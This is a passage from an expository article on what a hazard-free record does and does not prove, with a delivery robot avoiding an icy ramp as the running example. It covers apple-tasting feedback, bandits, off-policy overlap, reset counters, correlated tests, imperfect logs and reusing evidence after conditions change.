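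A safer policy therefore provides weaker evidence that the hazard is gone. Suppose a policy would limit expected falls on the ramp to one a year even if the hazard were still there. A year without falls can then multiply the odds that the hazard is gone by at most about 2.7, which raises a 50% belief to 73%. If the limit is 0.1 falls a year, the same record raises that belief only to 52.5%. For the same reason, learning agents that get good at avoiding a danger collect too little data about it.

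### Apple tasting

Learning theorists have studied this kind of one-sided feedback since *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, set out the basic model. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each. It finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes. For the robot, going down the ramp is tasting and taking the detour is discarding.

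Spam filters have the same problem because users often don't check what the filter removed, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting*. Courts also have it when they refuse to release people they expect to reoffend, because nobody learns whether those people would have.

Helmbold and colleagues compared this learner with one that sees every apple's true label. Suppose the fully informed learner would taste at most $M_+$ rotten apples and discard at most $M_-$ good ones. They showed how to convert it into an apple taster whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ apples is at most

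$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}.$$

The square root comes from the mistakes involved in checking. Suppose the taster samples a share $p$ of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then samples at most $pT$ rotten apples. If it is wrong about a kind of apple, it discards about $1/p$ good ones before it samples one and finds out, so with $M_-$ wrong rejections to correct, it discards about $M_-/p$ good apples. The total number of mistakes is smallest when $p = \sqrt{M_-/T}$. With 10,000 apples and one wrong rejection to correct, the taster should sample one discard in a hundred and expect up to 200 mistakes. A taster that never samples its discards could wrongly throw away all 10,000.

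Raman and colleagues proved that better reasoning can't always eliminate the extra mistakes caused by apple-tasting feedback. In one of their examples, only one kind of apple is good. With full feedback, a learner makes one mistake and then knows which kind is good. With apple-tasting feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If instead only one kind is bad, a learner can taste everything until it meets the bad kind, and again makes only one mistake. The difficulty therefore arises when the learner has to avoid most things by default.

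*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which apple to consider next. This helps with some sets of possible rules, but when only one kind of apple is good, mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of apples. The paper marks each discarded apple in the learner's history with a star instead of a label. A log kept this way would show 120 stars for the robot's 120 freezing-weather detours. The operator's log shows no falls, which is easy to misread as 120 successes.

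The sampling can follow a deterministic rule instead of being random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, when labels are noise-free, a deterministic rule can learn any class of apples that a randomised one can. A real ramp is harder to learn about because a robot often crosses ice without falling, so one safe trip is weak evidence that the ice is gone.

### Incomplete learning

Economists reached a similar result through the *bandit problem*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied it to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the result that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, a failure called *incomplete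 learning*.

*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives a simple case with one known option and one unknown option. For the robot, the known option is the detour, which always adds four minutes, and the unknown option is the ramp, where the loss is uncertain. If the robot chooses by its current beliefs alone and picks the detour, it learns nothing about the ramp. Its beliefs, including the probability that the ramp is better, stay the same, so it picks the detour again every day. In people, the same mechanism is called the hot stove effect.

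A single unlucky trial can make a learner avoid the better option permanently. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a learner that tries two options once each and then always picks the one with the better average. If the better option fails in its one trial and the worse one succeeds, the learner never goes back. With success rates of 90% and 60%, this happens 6% of the time. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that the learner can get stuck permanently on a decoy option even when the results keep fluctuating.

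Giving up on an option can be the right choice. The abstract of *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) reports that beliefs settle under general conditions, but not necessarily on the truth, and that complete learning is optimal in only some cases. Another experiment may not be worth running, depending on how much the agent values the future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that the Gittins index, a well-known optimal rule for bandits, leads to incomplete learning only if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The operator may therefore have good reason to leave the ramp untested, but that doesn't make the ramp any more likely to be safe.

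Harrison and colleagues also show that only the right kind of experiment is informative. Their seller knows that one of two demand curves is true. At price $p$, the chance of a sale is $1.4 - 0.9p$ under the first and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give 50%, so the seller learns nothing from a sale or a refusal. A seller who starts from even odds and always charges the best price for the current belief will drift towards that price. If the second curve is true, the seller never finds out, and if the first is true, the seller fails to find out half the time.

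The seller can avoid getting stuck by charging an experimental price whenever its belief comes close to the sticking point. In simulations with 2,000 customers, a seller whose experimental price was 0.5 lost about four customers' worth of profit because it didn't know the demand curve. A seller whose experimental price was 1 lost 144 customers' worth. Sending the robot down the ramp in July would be as uninformative as charging a price of 1.

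### The overlap condition

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected under an old one. This is what the operator is attempting with the log. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, explain that one common method reweights each recorded outcome by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

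the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the colder town, the new policy meets ice 1,000 times as often, so each of the ten icy trips counts about 1,000 times. With no falls, the estimate for the new policy is zero. If just one of those ten trips had ended in a fall, the estimate would have been one fall per 100 trips.

The method requires *overlap*, meaning that in any situation, the old policy must have had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. A robot that never uses the ramp in freezing weather violates this condition, and the weight has a zero in its denominator. Khan and colleagues split the new policy's value into a part where the two policies overlap, which the data can determine, and a part where they don't. The second part is *not identified*, meaning that different values of it would produce the same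 data. If the robot never uses the ramp, the log is the same whether $q = 0$ or $q = 0.9$, so a longer log doesn't help.

The operator can only estimate a range of expected falls, which depends on what they are willing to assume. If they know only that $q$ lies between 0 and 1, the expected number of falls from 120 icy trips a year could be anywhere from 0 to 120. Taking the detour for a century would not narrow that range.

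Khan and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with circumstances. Suppose the robot has used the ramp safely at temperatures down to 1°C, and the operator assumes that the chance of a fall rises by at most two percentage points per degree of cooling. At −4°C, the chance would be at most 10%. But water freezes at 0°C, so the risk could jump just below the lowest temperature in the data. More trips on mild days cannot test the assumption. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the assumed rate of change to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

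*DOLCE* (2025) describes another approach, which replaces the target policy with one that stays within the range of the old data. This could help an operator whose robots already use the ramp occasionally and might use it slightly more. It doesn't show what would happen if a robot that had always avoided the ice stopped doing so.

### Silence is not evidence that the hazard remains

A likelihood ratio of 1 also gives the operator no extra reason to think the gutter still leaks. The robot would have gone ten years without a fall even if a builder had mended the gutter nine years ago, so the record doesn't show that the detour is still necessary. The falls in the first winter are evidence that the ramp was dangerous then, and the detours since have added nothing to that evidence.

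The operator's belief can still change for other reasons. If builders in the town mend about one in ten leaking gutters each year, the chance that this one has been mended rises over time. But that conclusion rests on the repair rate, and it would be the same if the robot had not been used all year.

### Learning about a hazard while avoiding it

An agent can avoid a hazard and still learn about it if something it observes depends on whether the hazard is still present. Raman and colleagues note that apple tasting is a special case of *graph feedback*, a broader model in which a learner takes one action but may also see what other actions would have led to.

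Suppose the robot's detour passes the top of the ramp and its camera can look down it. On a freezing day, the camera detects ice 80% of the time if the gutter leaks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. One look that finds no ice has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.20$, or 4.75, in favor of no leak. Two such looks raise a 50% belief that the gutter doesn't leak to 96%, slightly more than 300 clean icy trips would if $q$ were 1%. Looking is much more efficient because the camera can detect ice directly, whereas a trip reveals it only if the robot falls. This calculation assumes that the camera's errors are independent. If clear ice looks like wet concrete on camera, the second look will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

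The robot could also learn from others who use the ramp. A postal worker who slips there shows that it still ices over. A postal worker who stays upright is weaker evidence, because boots may grip where wheels don't. Pooling logs across a fleet helps only if some of the robots still use the ramp. In the model Banihashem and colleagues study, every user can see all the earlier results, and there is still a real chance that they all give up on the better option. Someone else's avoidance can be informative if it responds to current conditions. For example, if a driver checks the ramp every morning and avoids it only when there is ice, a detour is evidence of ice.

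An agent may need a separate incentive to gather this kind of information. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* gives an example in which one of 100 options never has the best payoff but reveals more about the others. Many bandit algorithms ignore this option because they choose by expected reward and don't account for what they could learn. Similarly, inspecting the gutter delivers no groceries, so a robot that chooses each trip by its immediate reward will never do it.

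## How the choice and review of records mislead

Suppose the operator sends the robot down the ramp on every freezing day. If the ramp still ices over and 1% of trips end in a fall, 300 trips have only a 4.9% chance of producing no falls, which is why a clean record is persuasive. The 4.9% figure is correct only if the operator chose the 300 trips in advance and is judging only this ramp, the trips are independent, and the log records every fall. Without those conditions, hazards that remain produce clean records much more often.

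### Restarting the count

Many workplaces have a board showing the number of days since the last accident. An accident resets the count to zero, and the board no longer shows the earlier history. Suppose the operator keeps a similar board for the ramp, counting icy trips since the last fall, and will drop the constraint once the count reaches 300.

The robot will reach 300 eventually, even if nobody has touched the gutter. Each restart begins a new attempt, which succeeds with probability $(1-q)^n$. On average it takes $1/(1-q)^n$ attempts, and all but the last end in a fall, so the expected number of falls is $(1-q)^{-n} - 1$. Falls happen on a share $q$ of trips, so dividing by $q$ gives the expected number of trips:

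$$\frac{(1-q)^{-n} - 1}{q}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this comes to about 1,940 trips, including 19 falls. The board then shows 300, while the full log shows the true fall rate of 1%. Drekic and Spivey (2021), in *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes*, derive the exact distribution of the wait. The number of falls varies widely around its average because it follows a geometric distribution, as *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves for any run of successes.

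Shorter targets are even easier to reach. If the ramp were still as bad as in the first winter, with a fall on one icy trip in five, the robot would complete fourteen clean trips in a row after 109 trips on average. That is less than one winter's worth of trips, and the robot would fall about 22 times during them.

Choosing the period afterwards has a similar effect. If the operator can pick any 300 consecutive trips out of 600, the chance of finding 300 in a row without a fall at $q = 0.01$ rises from 4.9% to 20%, because such a run can begin with the first trip or just after a fall on any of the first 300.

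Restarting the count after a violation is reasonable if someone has since repaired the fault, as engineers do when a nuclear protection system fails a test. Otherwise, restarting discards the most informative part of the record. The simplest remedy is to choose the 300 trips before making them and count every fall.

An operator who wants to check the log every week needs an *anytime-valid* method, which keeps its guarantee even when someone can stop or audit the record at any time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence bounds lose their guarantee in that case. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the evidence in anytime-valid methods as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds.

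For the ramp, the hypothesis is that $q$ is at least 1%. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each icy trip that the robot will stay upright, at odds that would be fair if $q$ were exactly 1%. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The operator can therefore check the gambler's money at any time and relax the constraint once the gambler has 20 dollars.

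A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches the target after 299 clean trips, the same number as in the rule of three, but loses everything if there is a single fall. One who stakes half needs 595 clean trips, plus about 138 more for each fall. The gambler can't erase a loss by starting again with a fresh dollar, but resetting the board in effect does this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) bases audits on this principle, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses it to monitor control systems while they run.

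### Choosing among many constraints

An operator choosing which of many constraints to relax will naturally pick the ones with clean records. Of the earlier hundred ramps, ninety are live at $q = 0.01$. The operator would relax the constraint at the ten mended ramps and at about 4.4 live ones, so about 31% of those decisions would be wrong.

The operator mistakenly treats each record as if it were the only one, although each of the ninety live hazards had a chance to produce a clean record. The operator would have avoided this mistake by starting from the correct 10% prior.

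The error grows when some ramps have had fewer trips. A live ramp at $q = 0.01$ has a 74% chance of no falls in 30 icy trips. If half of the ninety live ramps had only 30 trips each, about 33 of those 45 would have clean records, compared with about two of the 45 that had 300. The operator would then be mistaken in 78% of the cases where it relaxed a constraint. Selecting for clean records favours the ramps with the least testing, and ramps that robots avoid altogether always have clean records.

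A stricter standard for each ramp reduces the error. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) addresses a similar problem, choosing settings for a trained model. It assumes that each setting's risk is above the limit until there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The operator can do the same for each ramp and then choose which kind of error to control. The table covers the case in which every ramp gets its full number of trips.

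| Rule for relaxing | Clean icy trips needed per ramp | Live hazards relaxed, on average | Share of relaxations that are wrong | Total icy trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each ramp alone at 95% | 300 | 4.4 | 31% | 30,000 |
| Keep the expected share of wrong relaxations below 5% | 528 | 0.4 | 4% | 52,800 |
| Keep the chance of even one wrong relaxation below 5% | 757 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 75,700 |
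| Shortlist the clean ramps and test them again | 300, then 300 more | 0.2 | 2% | 34,300 |

The 757 comes from dividing the allowed 5% by the number of ramps, so each ramp has to meet a 0.05% standard. The 528 comes from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose standard depends on how many constraints the operator relaxes. If the operator relaxes ten out of a hundred, the standard is 0.5%.

The second round of testing takes little work because only about fourteen ramps need it. The new trips were not used to make the shortlist, so each live ramp again has only a 4.9% chance of passing. If one wrong relaxation could kill someone, the operator should still prefer the strictest rule, because controlling the average error rate does not protect the person at a wrongly relaxed ramp.

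### Trials under the same conditions

Suppose clear ice covers the ramp on one freezing morning in ten, and a tenth of trips on those mornings end in a fall, while none do on other mornings. The overall probability of a violation is 1% per trip. If the robot makes 1,000 trips, one on each of 1,000 freezing mornings, the chance of a clean record is about 1 in 23,000. If it makes 100 trips on each of ten freezing mornings, the chance is 35%, which is the chance that none of the ten mornings has clear ice. The 1,000 trips then provide about as much evidence as 105 independent ones.

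Software tests can share conditions in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study a model with one extra quantity, the probability $\rho$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of $n$ clean trials is

$$(1-q)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\rho)\,q}{1-q}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\rho = q$, the trials are independent and this becomes $(1-q)^n$. When $\rho$ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. With $q = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the chance of 300 clean trips in a row is 73%, the same as for 31 independent trips. At $\rho = 1$, every trial turns out like the first, so a clean record of any length has a 99% chance.

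The assessor doesn't know $\rho$, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. They prove that if the assessor gives any nonzero probability to the trials being positively correlated, confidence that $q$ is below a given limit rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as clean trials accumulate.

This happens because a very long clean record is unlikely when the trials are independent and $q$ is above zero, even if $q$ is small. If the trials are perfectly correlated, a system with $q$ just above the limit produces such a record almost every time. Perfect correlation therefore remains a plausible explanation as the record grows, while independent trials with a nonzero $q$ become less plausible. The trials might be correlated because the tests all happened to be easy, or because the procedure for generating them never reached the inputs that cause failures.

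*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. In one example, 100,000 clean tests give a 99% upper bound on $q$ of 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are independent. If an assessor puts 0.35% of prior belief on positive correlation between tests, the bound rises to one in ten, more than 2,000 times higher.

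The result describes the worst case among beliefs the assessor hasn't ruled out, and perfect correlation is an extreme one. It doesn't mean that testing makes a system worse or that an assessor should stop early to keep confidence high. The operator could rule out perfect correlation by observing that some trips down the ramp end differently from others. Salako and Zhao find that a few early failures can even help, because perfectly correlated trials would all have failed or all have succeeded. Confidence that $q$ is small can then approach certainty, but only after many more clean trials. Early falls help much less with the claim that the gutter is mended, because the operator then has to explain the falls.

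Confidence also doesn't collapse if the assessor starts with some belief that $q$ is exactly zero, since a system without faults always produces a clean record. But it still has an upper limit. If the operator assigns a 50% chance that the gutter is mended and a 5% chance that the trips are positively correlated, the guaranteed confidence that $q$ is below 1% can't rise above about 91%, however many clean trips follow.

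Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall in a model of a driverless car's safety monitor, where long spells of benign driving conditions can hide a high error rate. Both analyses assume that the overall chance of failure stays the same, so they leave out seasons. A ramp that is dry from April to October breaks that assumption, and an operator who tested it only in summer would get no warning from either model.

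More trips on the same ten mornings would barely improve the ramp's record. The operator needs more mornings, spread over light frosts, hard frosts and thaws that refreeze overnight. When conditions hardly change within a morning, the operator should count mornings rather than trips as evidence. One trip on each of three hundred mornings is stronger evidence than a hundred trips on each of ten.

### Violations the log misses

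If the log catches only a share $\delta$ of falls, the chance of a recorded fall on one icy trip is $\delta q$. A clean log therefore puts a bound on $\delta q$ instead of $q$, and the rule of three becomes

$$q \approx \frac{3}{\delta n}.$$

Suppose the robot can right itself and the log records only falls that need a rescue, which are one in five. After 300 trips without a recorded fall, the upper bound on $q$ is 5% instead of 1%. The robot would need 1,500 such trips to bring the bound back to 1%. Late reports have the same effect until they arrive, and this problem has also occurred with AI agents.

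This correction works if the log misses falls at random and the operator knows how often. A dead sensor misses them all. If there is a 5% chance that the sensor is dead, a live hazard has at least a 5% chance of producing a clean log of any length. The likelihood ratio for a mended gutter can then never exceed 20, so a 50% belief can't rise above about 95%. If the chance of a dead sensor is 20%, the limit is about 83%.

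A clean record can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model an assessor who tests safety software using an *oracle*, a checker that decides whether each output is correct. In one example, the assessor is at first 99.6% confident that the software fails on at most one demand in 1,000. After 17,921 tests without a reported failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

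The assessor had expected the software to have a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000. At that rate, a working oracle should have reported about seven failures. The oracle reported none, so the probability that it was faulty rose from 0.6% to 47%. The assessor also believed that a faulty oracle often goes together with a faulty specification, and that software built to a faulty specification is likely to be unreliable. Doubting the oracle therefore made the assessor doubt the software too.

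Littlewood and Wright found such cases by numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. The example needs an unusual combination of beliefs, including a firm expectation of some failures, but the operator may well have that expectation. If the robot normally tips over on kerbs twice a month and the log has recorded no falls anywhere since October, the operator should check the sensor before concluding that the ramp prevented them.

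The effect can't occur for the claim that the hazard has gone. A mended ramp is certain to produce a clean log whether or not the sensor works, so

$$P(\text{gone} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(\text{gone})}{P(\text{clean})} \ge P(\text{gone}).$$

A clean log can make the operator less confident that falls are rare, but never less confident that the gutter is mended. Littlewood and Wright prove the second point for software that never fails.

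Even deciding what counts as a violation can take a lot of work. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a driverless car's monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, later data can show whether it missed a danger. If it intervenes and the car brakes safely, analysts can judge whether braking was necessary only by reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, and they may get this wrong. The study doesn't model such mistakes.

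It does measure the disadvantage of a log that counts errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no errors. But if the first error comes after about 900 billion clean decisions, an analyst who ignores the type of error would conclude that about 10 billion more clean decisions are enough to regain 95% confidence. Taking the type into account raises that to about 10 trillion. If the analyst can't rule out that the monitor almost never makes one of the two kinds of error, no number of clean decisions is enough. A log can therefore look adequate until the first violation shows that it lacks essential detail.

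Independent evidence helps with missed violations. In one of Littlewood and Wright's more ordinary examples, testing alone leaves a 12% doubt about the software, and so does checking it against its specification alone. Together they reduce the doubt to 4.5%. It would fall to 1.4% if the two doubts were unrelated, but a faulty specification can undermine both checks.

The operator can also test the log by staging falls. If someone tips the robot over 30 times and the log records every fall, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of falls it misses. Allowing for that share raises the bound based on 300 clean trips from 1% to only 1.1%. But the staged falls need to resemble the real ones, because a sensor that fails in freezing weather could still catch all 30 in a heated depot.

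## How much of an old record survives a change in the environment

A repair to the gutter would make the robot's old falls irrelevant, but a later change, such as a new leak, can do the same to its old trips without falls. Suppose the robot made 300 trips in icy conditions without a fall three winters ago, and no robot has used the ramp since. An operator who dismisses the first winter's falls as out of date should also give those 300 trips less weight.

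### A hazard that comes and goes

A simple model covers both kinds of change. At each step, a live hazard disappears with probability $a$, and a hazard that has gone returns with probability $b$. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the hazard is live at step $t$. If the agent has no exposures,

$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + b\,(1-p_t),$$

and therefore

$$p_t = \frac{b}{a+b} + \Big(p_0 - \frac{b}{a+b}\Big)(1-a-b)^t.$$

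The operator's belief drifts towards $b/(a+b)$, whatever it was at the start. Engineers use the same model for radio channels that switch between good and bad. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) describes the same drift for an unobserved channel. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (2008) says that a user who knows nothing about a channel's initial state can start from the long-run value.

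Suppose each step is a day, with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.0005$. An operator who is certain today that the ramp ices over should be only 48% sure after 1,000 days without exposures, and the probability eventually settles at one third. Confidence that the hazard has gone fades in the same way, so an operator who was 95% sure of it after the 300 clean trips should be only 73% sure 1,000 days later.

The passage of time can therefore justify some revision, but how much depends on the assumed rates. Every row of the table starts from certainty that the hazard is live, and only the rates differ. The robot takes the detour throughout, so its log is the same in every row.

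| Daily chance that a live hazard disappears | Daily chance that it returns | Probability it is live after 1,000 days | Long-run probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Never | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the first row, repairs last forever, so the operator eventually becomes certain, without a single exposure, that the hazard has gone. To choose between the rows, the operator needs outside information about how often repairs happen and how often they fail.

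People who monitor diseases face the same problem when an infection may have returned since the last negative tests. Fabijan, Caraguel and colleagues (2019), in *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations*, examined 22 years of clinical records from 13,081 koalas on Kangaroo Island, along with laboratory tests of 170 animals, and found no infections. For each year, they raised the probability that the island was free of the disease because no infection had been found, then lowered it to account for the chance that the disease had arrived that year. They had no good estimate of that chance, so they tried several. If an established infection would affect only 1% of koalas, the probability that the island is free of it is 96.5% with a 1% yearly chance of arrival and 38.9% with a 20% chance. If it would affect 10% of koalas, the probability stays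 above 99% in both cases. An infection that common would be hard to miss in a recent year's checks, so the older records matter much less.

A constant risk that a hazard will return also limits how confident anyone can become that it has gone, as *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* found for polio monitoring in Australia. Suppose the robot makes 120 icy trips each winter, and a mended gutter has a 17% chance each year of starting to leak again, with nobody repairing the new leak. If the hazard is present at $q = 0.01$, a winter's trips have a 70% chance of causing at least one fall. Over many clean winters, the operator's confidence that the hazard has gone levels off at about 91% at the end of each winter and drops to about 76% before the next.

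Even a fairly high probability that a hazard is gone can be a poor basis for withdrawing a safeguard. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to Nigeria, where monitors detected no wild poliovirus for 23 months from July 2014. The model gives an 85% probability that the country was free of the virus by the end of that period. In July 2016 monitors detected the virus again, and it had been circulating the whole time. This outcome is consistent with the model, which left a 15% chance that the virus was still present, but if health officials had stopped vaccinating, they would have done so while it was still spreading.

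### Carrying a record into new conditions

IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are the same as before. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this is too strict. A small change rarely makes a system much less reliable, so earlier experience is less relevant after the change but still has some value as evidence.

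Pooling the old and new records is also a mistake. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that when engineers have more data on an old system, their estimate approaches the new system's failure rate more slowly. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 clean trips down a mended ramp, and then a new leak makes it fall on 1% of trips. After another 1,000 trips, with ten falls, an operator who pools all the trips would estimate a rate of 0.5%, half the true one.

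Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to give the old record partial credit. Their example is a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the mix of weather, light and traffic changes. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, where a scenario is a short stretch of driving. The assessor makes these assumptions:

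- The car has had no failures in either season.
- In each season, there is an 80% probability that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- There is a 90% probability that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The last assumption is the "no worse than before" condition. In the example, the reason for it is that the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, conservative Bayesian inference gives the assessor 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

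The conclusion depends mostly on the condition, and the 90% is a judgement, not a figure calculated from the 14% and 9%. The example also uses evidence from a harder season to judge a milder one, which is easier than the reverse. An operator with a summer of clean trips down the ramp has to do the reverse and judge the risk in winter.

More evidence from the old setting can even reduce confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. A very long clean record suggests that the old setting was almost perfectly safe, which is much harder for a new setting to match than mediocre safety. The assessor's original confidence was about the two settings in general, and it doesn't rule out that the new one is dangerous if the old one was nearly perfect. In one of their examples, confidence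 starts to fall after about 500 million clean demands.

Under a stricter condition called *unconditional improvement*, more old evidence never reduces confidence. The assessor's confidence that the new setting is no worse must be the same whatever the old setting's true failure rate was. This can be reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor, because any demand that defeats the new system would also have defeated the old one. Even then, if the assessor is 90% sure that the change did no harm, an endless clean record from before the change can guarantee only 90% confidence before trials begin in the new setting.

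### Relaxing a constraint is also a change of context

When the operator relaxes the constraint, exposure to the hazard usually increases, because failures that the constraint used to prevent can now occur. This is the opposite of what happens in the example of the added monitor.

Salako and colleagues describe when a record from a test environment supports a claim about normal use. Each type of demand must be as likely to cause a failure in normal use as in the tests, and the riskier types must have been at least as common in the tests. The robot's clean year doesn't meet the second condition, because it included no trips down the icy ramp, which would make up 4% of trips on the short route. The new policy would be no worse if a builder had mended the gutter, but the operator can't assume the repair in order to prove that it happened.

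If the assessor knows how the mix of demands will change, there is a more direct way to discount the old record. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, developed it for systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. For each type of demand, divide its share in future use by its share in the old tests, and let $S$ be the largest of these ratios. Then $N$ clean tests count as only

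$$N' = \frac{N}{S}.$$

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its failure probability. Only six of the tests involved one rare type of demand. If that type rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, it becomes 51 times as common ($S = 51$), and the 3,000 tests count as about 59. The bound rises to about 5% by this rule, or 4% by an exact calculation. Passing another 300 tests of the rare type would lower it to 0.22%.

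For the fleet in the colder town, $S$ is the ratio of the new exposure rate to the old one, which is 1,000, so the fleet's 100,000 clean trips count as 100.

Under the same rule, much more of the driverless car's record still counts. If only the share of adverse scenarios changes between the seasons, the largest ratio is $0.91/0.86$, and 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 945 summer ones instead of 120. Even in the harder direction, 1,000 summer scenarios count as 643 winter ones. The two methods use different kinds of statistics, but the gap probably comes mostly from their assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule requires the failure probability for each type of demand to stay the same, which is a much stronger assumption than 90% confidence that the overall rate has not risen.

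An assessor can reuse the relevant part of an old record only if the log includes the conditions of each trial. Salako and Muhammad describe how a driverless car's log could tag every decision with the software version, the weather, the type of road and the speed. An assessor could then count only the decisions made under the relevant conditions. A log that records only "no fall today" doesn't allow this. Even a change of task can matter. Coursey and colleagues saw violations jump when a simulated robot switched from a faucet task to a button task, although the definition of safety stayed the same.

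### Constraints that follow the context

An agent can instead adjust its constraints using evidence about the context, such as how dense the traffic is, without waiting to count violations. LILAC+, a method that Tomashevskiy published in May 2026, does this for a simulated car merging onto a highway. It tracks traffic density, how aggressively other drivers behave and how noisy the sensors are. It forecasts these conditions from how often they have followed one another before, much like a larger version of the two-state model. It then sets three kinds of limit:

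- **Context-based constraints** set the gaps and closing speeds that the car must respect in the current and forecast traffic.
- **Adaptation-speed constraints** compare how fast conditions are about to change with the largest recent change the car handled safely. They tighten the limits if the forecast change is faster. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a separate method around this comparison.
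- **Budget constraints** divide the remaining allowance for safety costs among the remaining steps, and reduce each step's share when the forecast risk is high.

Under strong changes in traffic, a car without constraints averaged 165.1 violations per run. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.76, and LILAC+, which adapts the constraints, reduced it to 1.55. The fixed constraints therefore accounted for 98% of the improvement. Adapting them removed two thirds of the remaining violations but lowered the reward by 8%.

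The budget constraints loosen in response to a clean record. In the simplest form, a budget of 10 for 100 steps allows a cost of 0.1 per step at first, and 0.2 per step after 50 steps without any cost. The total stays within the budget, but the per-step limit doubles without evidence that the road has become safer.

The test also made detecting the context, the hardest part, easy because the car's detector read the traffic settings directly from the simulator. The grocery robot would have the same advantage if someone told it every morning whether the gutter leaked. Tomashevskiy warns that the constraints may be wrong if the detector is inaccurate or the conditions are unlike any the forecaster has encountered.

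A second method, which Tomashevskiy published in September 2026, has to infer the context. At the start of each drive, a neural network estimates the conditions from how traffic responds to the car's first few actions. Another network forecasts the conditions for at least ten drives ahead, with a margin of error based on its past mistakes. The method then makes a pessimistic prediction of the car's distance from other vehicles and rejects any manoeuvre that would bring it too close under the worst conditions within that margin. If no manoeuvre passes, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

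Without the safety layer, collision rates rose from about 5.5% when conditions stayed the same to between 16% and 19% when conditions had a 50% chance of changing before each drive. With the layer, collision rates stayed below 1%. Across four road layouts, the layer reduced collisions by 87% to 97% on average. The table compares versions of the method when conditions had a 30% chance of changing before each drive.

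| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
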